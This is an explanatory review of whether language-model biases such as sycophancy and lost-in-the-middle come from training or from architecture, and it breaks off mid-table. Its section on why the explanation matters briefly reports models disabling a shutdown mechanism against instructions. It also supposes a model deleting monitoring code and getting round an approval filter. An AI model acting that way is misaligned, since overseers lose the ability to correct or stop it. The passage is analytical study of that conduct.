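# Learned dispositions and structural artifacts in language model behavior: how to tell them apart

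## How a model's behavior comes about, and what each explanation claims

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Chat assistants and AI agents are language models with extra training and some added software. They have recurring faults, such as overlooking facts in the middle of long documents and agreeing with people who are wrong. Some faults come from what a model learned in training. Others come from how it is built, such as how it splits text into pieces or which paths information takes inside it. Both causes can produce identical output, which makes it hard to predict where a fault will turn up next or to choose a repair.

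Suppose a user tells a model about a bet over which mountain is tallest, in which a friend named Everest and the user named Kilimanjaro, and asks who wins. If the model answers that the user does, this could be flattery, but the user's answer also came last in the prompt, and models can favor whatever came last. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) ran bets of this kind on 100 factual questions, 50 times per wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) declared a wrong user the winner in 17.88% of trials when the user's claim came first and in 24.52% when it came last, so the order of the claims made a difference of 6.6 percentage points. The other 17.88% is not all flattery either, since it includes plain errors.

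### From prompt to output

A prompt first passes through a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The network receives only these numbers, not the letters. Each number selects an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of values learned in training. A stack of layers then repeatedly revises the vector at each position in the prompt.

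A layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For attention, every position computes three vectors from its current one: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j gives a raw score Z_ij, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

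A_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik)

Position i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the mountain bet, the position just before the answer might put most of its weight on "Kilimanjaro", the word "I", or the question.

Most current models add a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so A_ij is zero whenever j is later than i. If the friend's claim comes first, the vectors for the user's claim can draw on it, but not the reverse. Every later position can draw on the first token, both directly and through the positions in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a simplified network, the mask alone concentrates influence on the first token as the number of layers grows.

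Attention scores contain no information about order, so designers add a positional encoding. The common rotary type rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their match depends on the distance between them. Another type subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, which directly favors recent tokens.

Residual connections carry each position's own signal past a layer unchanged and add it to the layer's output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

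new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

The end of the prompt has an advantage because the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, and that position's own signal has a direct path to the final layer.

The network converts the last vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software outside the network then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the process again. In the bet, the behavior depends on two probabilities, one for "You" and one for "Friend". When they are close, a small change from any source can flip the answer.

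### Training, and the software around the model

Training sets the values in the embeddings, the attention and the feed-forward networks. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "the" after "to be or not to". The penalty is high, and the update makes "be" more likely next time. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

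Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment follows, using human judgments of which of two responses is better (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*). Some developers also add rewards for answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. Models that had finished only supervised fine-tuning already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference alignment, the stage that researchers have mostly blamed for it.

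A deployed model also runs inside other software. A hidden system prompt usually precedes the user's text, and filters may rewrite the reply. According to CSET, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, users noticed that it refused to criticize China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the network and ran it themselves. Scaffolding, software that feeds a model's replies back into a longer exchange, also affects behavior. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy under increasing amounts of scaffolding and found that giving in under pressure lowered the models' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. Causes in the surrounding software are worth ruling out before looking for causes inside the network.

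### Dispositions and artifacts

A learned disposition is a tendency caused by the data or rewards in a model's training, and it would change if the data or rewards had been different. A structural artifact is a regularity in behavior caused by the tokenizer, the network's architecture or the input format, and it would change if these had been different. "Disposition" here does not imply that the model wants anything.

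The clearest structural claim comes from *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), which calculates how strongly each position in a prompt influences the output of a causal network at initialization, when its weights are still random. The beginning and end of the prompt already have much more influence than the middle. Training data can't have caused this pattern, because it exists before training. But training data can still strengthen or cancel it, so the calculation doesn't establish how a finished assistant will behave.

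Behavior can be written as a function B(S, D), where B is some measured rate, S is the structure and D is everything in the training data and rewards. A structural explanation predicts that B changes when S changes and D stays fixed. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides fourteen models for testing this on tokenizers. The models have the same architecture, data, training budget and initialization but different tokenizers. An explanation from training predicts that B changes when D changes and S stays fixed. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) tested this on retrievers, models that find relevant documents by comparing vectors. Eight pretrained models were each fine-tuned on four datasets, which differed only in whether the relevant passage was at the beginning, middle or end of a document, or equally often in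 each. In all eight models, retrieval worked best near the position that the fine-tuning data had favored, although some earlier tendencies persisted.

Those results also show why swapping the order of the claims in the bet cannot identify the source of the model's sensitivity to order. The swap leaves the model unchanged and establishes only that order affects its answer. A positional encoding that favors nearby tokens could produce that sensitivity, and so could training text in which the latest statement usually took precedence.

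### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a laboratory built four versions of a model and gave each the bet with the user's wrong answer last. Two versions have a positional encoding that favors nearby tokens, and two have one that treats all distances equally. Within each pair, one model's training included many examples of agreeing with users and the other's included none. The invented figures below show how often each version sides with the user.

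| | No examples of agreement (D0) | Many examples of agreement (D1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral encoding (S0) | 5% | 15% |
| Encoding that favors nearby tokens (S1) | 9% | 31% |

A factor's main effect is the average change it produces. Changing the encoding adds 9 − 5 = 4 points in the left column and 31 − 15 = 16 in the right, so the main effect of structure is 10 points. Changing the training adds 15 − 5 = 10 points in the top row and 31 − 9 = 22 in the bottom, so the main effect of training is 16 points.

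The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when the factors combine. If the two effects simply added up, the last cell would be 5 + 4 + 10 = 19%. It is 31%, so the interaction is 12 percentage points. Subtracting one encoding effect from the other gives the same number (16 − 4 = 12), though some textbooks report half of it. Interactions like this arise easily in a system that must output one word or another, because two influences can each be too weak to make "You" more likely than "Friend" but strong enough together.

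When training and encoding interact, no single number describes how much of a behavior is structural. For the model with the 31% rate, a neutral encoding alone would lower the rate by 16 points, and different training alone would lower it by 22. Doing both would lower it by 26 points rather than 38, because the two separate figures include the same 12 points. Reports that structure explains 16 points and that it explains 4 may therefore both be correct, since the first measures the effect of encoding under the original training and the second measures it under the different training.

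A model's bias can depend on both its training data and its design. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences in which the answer always sat at the first or the last position. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding developed only a bias toward the first position, while networks with a positional encoding developed biases toward both.

Experiments on larger models tend to vary several causes at once. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) crossed two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a choice that shifts when a treatment's survival rate is restated as a death rate. The results clustered more by base model than by instruction data. But OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the finding separates early causes from late ones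 but only partly separates S from D. An outsider studying a finished commercial model can observe only one combination of causes and must estimate the results of the others, so separating the causes may not always be possible.

### Chance and misreading

Some of a model's behavior comes from chance. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the training data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce somewhat different models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small models and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. But averages can hide variation in a particular behavior. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one experiment with three seeds. The baseline's average benchmark score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, while the effect of the intervention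 on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

Variation between training runs affects estimates of interactions the most. If each cell of the table comes from one training run, and independent runs of the same recipe vary with standard deviation σ, a main effect has a standard error of σ and the interaction has a standard error of 2σ. A laboratory that trains one model per cell can easily find an interaction that would disappear with a new seed.

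In a misread situation, the model acts badly because it misunderstood its instructions or surroundings. In a mild case from the bets, the question is what the happiest place on Earth is, and the answer key lists Finland as correct and Disneyland as wrong. A model that awards the bet to a user who said Disneyland may have thought the question was about the theme park's slogan. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a more serious case. Models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to, which looked like self-preservation. Investigators found that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The behavior stopped once the prompt stated that shutdown did, with no change to the architecture or training.

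Knowing that a behavior is learned does not settle what the model learned. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on factual questions accompanied by a claim supporting a wrong answer. The claim swayed the models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source than when the user made it. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference to how much it deferred. Apparent attempts to please the user may therefore come largely from a tendency to give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. Still, an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

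### Why the explanation matters

A behavior can do the same harm whichever of these explanations is correct. If a patient asks a chatbot to confirm a wrong dose and it does, the danger is the same whether the cause was a habit of agreement, the order of the sentences in the prompt or a misunderstanding.

The explanations make different predictions about the next case. A bias toward the last item should also appear when a model compares two job applicants and the user has expressed no opinion. A habit of agreeing with the user should appear wherever the prompt states the user's view, and a misreading of the instructions should end when someone clarifies them. The explanations also call for different fixes, and choosing the wrong one costs money or leaves the danger in place. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. If the model was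 confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter.

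## Why models neglect the middle of a long prompt

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy was high when the document was near the beginning or end and lower when it was in between, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". The left arm of the U shows primacy, the extra influence of the first items in a prompt, and the right arm shows recency, the extra influence of the last. Chowdhury lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude among the models that did badly when the answer was in the middle, and mentions later studies that found the same curve in legal analysis and code completion.

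Those are old models, and the curve may not carry over to newer ones or to other tasks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested coding agents, which write software with little supervision and read a file of standing instructions as they work. It placed a rule at five positions in the file and measured how often the agents followed it. The test found no significant U-shape (p = 0.94, when the usual threshold is below 0.05), and the agents followed rules near the top only slightly more often. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a shallow U. A standing rule also differs from a buried fact, because no question at the end of the prompt refers back to it. The result is a good reason not to assume a U in every task, but it doesn't establish how well current models answer questions about the middle of a long document.

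### Influence before any training

Chowdhury's structural account starts from a network with random weights. Its queries and keys are random vectors with many dimensions, and the scaled products of such vectors are close to zero, so all the raw attention scores are about equal. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. The causal mask lets position i draw on i positions, itself included, so each of them gets a weight of 1/i. These weights form a matrix M:

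M_ij = 1/i if j ≤ i, and 0 if j > i

Suppose each position in a four-token prompt draws equally on itself and every token before it. The first position draws only on itself, the second takes half from each of the first two tokens, the third takes a third from each of the first three, and the fourth takes a quarter from each of the four. After one layer, all four tokens have the same influence on the last position, so the middle tokens are at no disadvantage.

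The second layer averages again, but its inputs are already mixtures. Position 1 still contains only token 1. Token 1 also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. The last position takes a quarter of each, so the influence of token 1 after two layers is

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

Token 4 is present only in position 4, where it makes up a quarter, so its influence is ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06. The first token has more than eight times the influence of the last, although no weight in the network favors it. These influences are the bottom row of M², the matrix multiplied by itself. With H layers, they are the bottom row of M^H.

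Residual connections change the result. Chowdhury represents a layer that has them as a mixture:

N = (1 − α)I + αM

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged, and α is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. With α = 0.5, two layers give N² = ¼(I + 2M + M²). The three terms stand for signals that bypass both attention steps, one of them, or neither. The sum is ¼ × (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.06) = 0.39 for token 4 and ¼ × (0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.52) = 0.26 for token 1.

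The same arithmetic gives the influence of each token on the last position for other depths and other values of α:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no residual connections | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 layers, no residual connections | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, α = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 layers, α = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
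| 10 layers, α = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Two layers with α = 0.5 produce a U-shaped curve. Ten such layers do not, because only 0.5^10 of the last token's signal, about a thousandth, bypasses attention in every layer, and the first token dominates. Lowering α to 0.1 restores the U shape. Even in this simple calculation, the shape depends on how much each layer mixes positions.

In both U-shaped rows the lowest value belongs to token 3, right next to the last token, and longer prompts have the same oddity. Chowdhury writes position as a fraction x of the prompt's length and shows that, without residual connections, influence after H layers follows

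(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two or more layers, this grows without limit toward the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections raise the middle somewhat and add a spike at the end that is only one token wide. A document near the end of a prompt is much longer than that, and the question usually comes after it. The derivation therefore plausibly explains the left arm of the 2023 curve, but not most of the right arm.

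### Untrained and trained networks compared

The derivation omits the feed-forward networks and normalization steps of a real model, so Chowdhury checked it on complete architectures. The main test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, with random weights and prompts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured how much a tiny change to the embedding at each position would affect the model's output scores. The measured ranking of positions was almost identical to the formula's, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

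Removing the rotary positional encoding from the untrained network made practically no difference. Rotating a random vector yields another random vector, so the attention weights stay equal on average. Chowdhury removed the encoding only from Qwen2, but untrained GPT-2 networks with 12 and 24 layers, which use a different kind of positional encoding, had the same U-shaped pattern. Positional encodings may still matter after training, when queries and keys are no longer random.

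The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B still had a U-shaped curve when averaged over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. Its peak was about 1,000 times as high as its lowest point, up from about 100 times before training. The spike at the last token had spread over the final 10 to 15% of the prompt, enough to cover a question and perhaps some of the text before it. New spikes had also appeared at the joins between documents. When Chowdhury strung together 300-token excerpts with no separators, these spikes came every 300 tokens in the trained network but did not appear in the untrained one.

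Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the structural valley, and suggests that this is because positions with little influence on the output also receive weak corrections during training, so the network is slower to learn to use them. In a trial run of 100 training steps on 50 documents, the middle fell further behind the end. But much the same would happen if the network were learning from its data to rely on recent words, which are often the best guide to the next word in ordinary text. Neither comparison varied the data, so neither can distinguish between the two explanations.

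This measure also differs from the 2023 finding, which was about right and wrong answers. A trained network computes its attention weights from the content of the prompt, so a question can raise the weight of a passage that would otherwise have almost none. A model may therefore be able to retrieve facts from a position when asked for them, even if that position has little influence on average. Chowdhury explicitly declines to equate the measure with retrieval accuracy.

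*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that, in the layers of a trained model most involved in retrieval, attention to the key item was higher when the item was at the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, so low attention is a plausible immediate cause of the errors. However, training shaped those attention weights, so the similarity does not show where the pattern came from.

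### Whether structure forces a U

Chowdhury calls the effect a "structural inevitability" but allows that targeted training might overcome it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, disproved the strong version of this claim with a few tiny counterexamples. One network keeps the causal mask, but the matrix that produces its value vectors is zero, so attention adds nothing and the mask gives early positions no advantage. In another, every layer passes its input unchanged through the residual connections. If the objective then scores predictions at all positions equally, the influence profile is flat.

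Even two U-shaped contributions can have a sum that isn't U-shaped. Suppose the residual path contributes 1, ½ and 1 at the start, middle and end of the prompt, while attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Huan and Yuan measure influence by squaring, so each contribution alone gives a U shape of 1, ¼ and 1. Adding the two contributions before squaring gives 0, 1 and 0, so the middle has all the influence.

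Nobody would deploy a network whose attention does nothing, and these examples don't contradict Chowdhury's result for random weights. But they show that a trained network need not have a U-shaped bias just because untrained networks start with one. Their most practical lesson is that the bias depends partly on where the network's output is scored. The residual path favors the last token only because a chatbot's answer begins there. Pretraining scores predictions at every position equally, so the same path favors no region of the text. Some of what looks like a property of the architecture therefore comes from always asking for the answer at the end.

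Other structures favor different parts of the prompt. Wu and colleagues analyzed attention with a causal mask and a penalty of m per token of distance, but without residual connections. They calculated that after t layers, influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens before the end. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak would be about 230 tokens before the end, near the middle of a 500-token prompt.

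Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, made the account more realistic by replacing the constant α with a separate value for each layer, measured in trained models. Under an assumption that holds almost exactly in the models they checked, they proved that the causal mask moves influence toward the start with every added layer. Strong residual connections and positional encodings that favor nearby tokens both move it toward the end. Over many layers, the sum of the α values determines whether later tokens keep any influence. In the four-token table, two layers at 0.5 and ten layers at 0.1 both sum to 1 and give similar curves. With ten layers at 0.5, the sum is 5 and the first token dominates.

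They then compared predicted and measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured error as the average distance, as a share of the prompt's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. The error averaged 0.09 with the layer-by-layer values, against 0.60 with a constant of one half and 0.62 with no residual connections. They also strengthened or weakened attention inside six of the models, and the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would increase or decrease in all 24 comparisons.

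For the five models that penalize distance directly, Herasimchyk and colleagues could leave the prompt's content out of the calculation. They used only the mask, the penalty and the measured mixing values, and the errors were still between 0.02 and 0.15. So the average influence curve in these models depends very little on what the text is about. The evidence from the five models with rotary encoding is weaker because the calculation had to include attention patterns that came from training.

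However, a theory can predict well without identifying a structural cause. Training sets the balance between attention and the residual path, so a theory that takes this balance from trained models depends partly on what they learned. Chowdhury made this objection to an earlier version of the work, and it still applies. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave how influence relates to retrieval errors to future research.

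*Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) does contain a proof about retrieval, but in a much simpler model, where each token is a point on a circle. At each layer, earlier tokens pull each point toward themselves, and nearby tokens pull harder than distant ones. After the last layer, the final token is read as the vocabulary word nearest to it on the circle, and retrieval succeeds if that word is the one at a chosen place in the prompt. For random prompts and a sufficiently shallow network, Duerinckx and colleagues proved that a smoothed version of the success rate, as a function of the chosen place, is to leading order U-shaped with a single lowest point.

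In this model, the mask again produces primacy, but recency comes from the preference for nearby tokens, which Chowdhury's derivation does not use. Both proofs therefore produce the same curve but explain recency differently. The toy model also retrieves poorly, because the part of its success rate that depends on position shrinks in proportion to the length of the prompt, leaving roughly the rate expected from guessing. Looking up a fact requires trained weights, which the proof leaves out.

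### What the training data add

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on unbiased data, in which the answer was equally likely to be at any of eight positions. The networks still did better on early positions, and this advantage grew with the number of layers. Positional encodings reduced it, but accuracy never followed a U-shaped curve. Among the data mixtures they tried, only the one that favored both the first and the last position produced that curve. The mask caused primacy even when the data were unbiased, but strong recency required training data that favored late positions.

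Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested the data's role most directly. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One group of models did free recall, which meant repeating the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. A second group did running span, which meant repeating only the last one to seven nouns. A third group did both tasks for each list.

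Models trained on free recall alone remembered nearly every item, wherever it was in the list. They showed primacy only in the order of recall, since they tended to start with the first item and work forward. Training on running span, which tests only the end of the list, produced recency, as expected. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped pattern in recall of the full list, remembering both ends better than the middle. The Llama model still made almost no errors, but it now started its recall from either end of the list.

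According to Chowdhury's measurements, GPT-2 starts out with a U-shaped influence curve, yet a GPT-2 trained on a task that needs every position equally had near-perfect recall, including in the middle. The initial bias described by the structural account therefore did not prevent the network from learning to use the middle, at least for 64 items. All three groups had the same architecture and differed only in the task, so the difference between a nearly flat accuracy curve and a U was learned.

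Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in a task closer to text prediction. The model sees a list, then a fragment of it, and must fill in what follows. Models performed almost perfectly when the fragments were sampled evenly or mainly from the end of the list. Mixing the two produced a U-shaped curve, though a much shallower one in the Llama model. The researchers describe the U as a sensible adaptation to both kinds of demand and note a parallel in human memory, since people also recall the first and last items on a list best. Real training text plausibly involves a similar mix of demands, but these experiments don't establish that, because they used random words and symbols.

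A recurrent network, an older design that reads items one at a time, also started its recall at the beginning of the list after free-recall training. T5, whose encoder lets each position draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, was about equally likely to start anywhere. This suggests that primacy depends on processing text in one direction, and that the transformer's causal mask is only one way to produce it. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its masking, so this is not a controlled comparison.

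### Attention sinks

Many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step within a layer) put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks are an obvious candidate for the cause of primacy, and they are partly structural and partly learned.

Wu and colleagues use a graph to explain why some positions dominate. Each token is a dot, with an arrow to every token that can attend to it, including itself. In a four-token prompt, two layers allow four routes from token 1 to token 4, because the signal can pass through any of the four positions. Only one route leads from token 4 to itself. Training can weaken an arrow but can't delete it, since softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. With enough layers, and without residual connections, the token that can reach all the others comes to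 dominate.

This argument covers trained networks as well as random ones, provided the weights stay within bounds, and it yields predictions for other masks. If each position can see only a fixed window of recent tokens, the first token of the whole prompt should still dominate, rather than the first token in each window. If every position can see the first K tokens, all K should share the dominance. Earlier experiments had found sinks in these places, and had found that sinks weaken when a function that can set attention weights to zero replaces softmax. Changing the structure therefore moves or weakens the sink, as a structural explanation predicts.

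Chowdhury goes further and argues that geometry forces sinks into existence before training starts, but this conflates the first token's influence with concentrated attention. In an untrained network, the attention weights are equal, and the first token gains influence only through accumulation across many layers. Heads that send most of their weight to a single token develop during training, though structure seems to determine where the sink forms.

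To find out what sinks do, Salvatore and colleagues disabled the attention layers in their trained models that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Free recall fell most at the first item but also declined over the rest of the list. Running span did not change significantly. Among the models trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 versions completely lost their U-shaped curve and much of their accuracy, while the Llama model lost accuracy only near the beginning. Disabling a whole layer is a crude intervention, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage. The sink evidently helps the model recall the entire list, so removing it flattens the curve but worsens recall.

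### How much is structural

The evidence for a structural origin is stronger for primacy than for recency. Early tokens have more influence even in untrained networks, and this advantage follows from the causal mask without any bias in the data and grows with depth. Its effect on accuracy still depends on training, as the free-recall models show. For recency, the network's structure favors only the final token, apart from whatever the positional encoding adds. The broader advantage for material near the end appears in Qwen2 only after training, and in the list experiments only when the task rewards it.

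Chowdhury's measurements on Qwen2 come closest to quantifying how much of the dip in the middle predates training. In the trained network, influence at the peak is a thousand times greater than at the lowest point. That ratio was already 100 at initialization, and training multiplied it by ten, so two thirds of the dip's depth on a logarithmic scale predates training. But these measurements cover only influence in one small model, and nobody has shown that the dip in accuracy divides the same way. The GPT-2 experiments suggest it doesn't, since the choice of task alone determined whether the model was weak in the middle at all.

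Separating the effects of training data and architecture would require a table like the one for the mountain bet, with two architectures crossed with two kinds of training. Salvatore and colleagues filled in three of the four cells, leaving out T5 trained on the combined tasks. GPT-2's accuracy curve was almost flat after training on free recall and U-shaped after training on the combined tasks, while T5's was flat after free recall. If T5 also developed a U-shaped curve after the combined tasks, the data alone would be enough to cause neglect of the middle. If it developed only a recency effect, the U would come from an interaction between the training tasks and the direction in which the network reads.

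## Recency bias and how it mixes with agreeing with the user

Recency also affects prompts of only a few lines, where the model can easily find everything. The early evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the case it has to answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 movie reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label new ones. After one negative and then one positive example, a small version of GPT-3 labeled 88.5% of the new reviews correctly. Putting the positive example first cut that to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

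GPT-3 tended to repeat the label nearest the end of its prompt. After three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, it repeated the last example's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than it should have, compared with 8.5 points for the first example's answer.

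GPT-3 also favored labels that appeared often in the examples and words that were common in its pretraining text. Zhao and colleagues corrected all of these biases with one method, contextual calibration. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which should favor neither label, and found that one prompt still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Calibration divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and picks the larger result. A review that scores 60% positive then gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so its label changes to negative.

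Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points, though it did little where GPT-3 was already accurate. It also needs a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. "N/A" arguably follows from "N/A", so the model's answer to the empty input is not a bias, and correcting for it introduces a bias. Even when calibration works, it measures only the total bias toward each label, so its success doesn't show whether structure or training produced that bias.

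Newer models depend much less on position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct option in multiple-choice questions at each position from A to D and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. With five solved examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. When the prompt instead held 20 documents, GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points depending on where the relevant document was, so the tendency to overlook documents in the middle had nearly disappeared.

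Step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap further, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions. Solved examples widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. These gaps include preferences for any position, so recency may account for only part of them.

### The bets in full

In those tests, nobody in the prompt has a stake in the answer. Ben Natan and Tsur designed their bets to measure the effect of order both with and without a user who has a stake. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common mistakes, and each had one correct and one wrong answer.

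The first bet was between two of the user's friends. Across 10,000 prompts per model, each answer came first half the time, so a model without order bias should have picked each friend equally often. Gemini and Mistral Large favored the second friend, deviating from the expected result by 6.95% and 3.11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no significant preference. (Ben Natan and Tsur call the Gemini model 2.5 Pro in their abstract and 2.5 Flash in their list of models, so it is unclear which one they tested.)

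The second bet was between the user and a friend. It had four wordings, because the user could be right or wrong and the user's answer could come first or last. All four models sided with the user more often when the user's answer came last, whether it was right or wrong, though for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.8 points when the user was right.

The published figures give the rate at which each model sided with the user. When the user was right, the remainder is the rate at which the model sided with a friend who was wrong. Putting the figures in this form shows how often a wrong answer won, depending on who gave it and where it stood:

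| | Friend wrong, first | Friend wrong, last | User wrong, first | User wrong, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 18.4% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Large | 11.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini would look about equally sycophantic in a test that used only the last column. But GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer 14.8% of the time when it came from the friend and was given first, so neither the user nor recency explains most of its 24.5% rate. Attributing the wrong answer to the user adds 3.1 points, moving it to the end adds 0.8, and doing both adds another 5.8 beyond the sum of the two. Gemini accepted the friend's wrong answer only 1.0% of the time when it was given first. Attributing the answer to the user adds 11.5 points, moving it to the end adds 10.0, and doing both adds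 another 1.4 beyond their sum.

Averaging over the other factor, as in the calculation with the two encodings, gives the main effects in percentage points:

| | User effect | Order effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6.0 | +3.7 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +12.2 | +10.7 | +1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −13.8 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −9.5 | +5.5 | −6.8 |

Claude and Mistral tended to side against the user. Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that post-training on human ideas of fairness made these models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would make someone else lose the bet, but did not test this. The tendency disappeared when they removed the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?" The user effect therefore depends on the situation, and a measurement from one situation may not hold in another.

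Ben Natan and Tsur conclude that recency and sycophancy amplify each other, which they call "constructive interference". The split supports this for GPT-4o, but Gemini's two effects mostly just add up, and the result for Gemini depends on the scale. Measured in odds (the chance that the wrong answer wins divided by the chance that it loses), moving the wrong answer to the end multiplied Gemini's odds by about 12 when the friend gave it and by only 2.2 when the user did, so order mattered less for the user's answer. GPT-4o's odds rose by a factor of 1.06 for the friend's answer and 1.49 for the user's, so its interaction is positive on both scales.

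The sample is also smaller than it looks. Ben Natan and Tsur set the models' randomness to zero, so the 50 repeats of each prompt were probably nearly identical, but their significance tests counted each repeat as a separate observation. With 100 questions, GPT-4o's interaction of 5.8 points amounts to about six questions. The printed prompts also always list "You" before "Friend" as the possible replies, so the user effect would include any preference for the first option or for the word "You".

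Despite these weaknesses, the design improves on a single agreement rate. For instance, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' unsupported wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Without the other three cells, such a figure can't show how much of the agreement is due to the user.

### Moving the claim or the instructions

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, tested order with an invented expert in place of the user. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, a sentence about the expert's credentials and the expert's wrong claim about the answer. Moving the claim to the end, with its wording unchanged, made all five models defer to it more often:

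| | Claim earlier | Claim last | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 50% | 60% | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.0-8B, post-trained | 67% | 76% | 9.6 |
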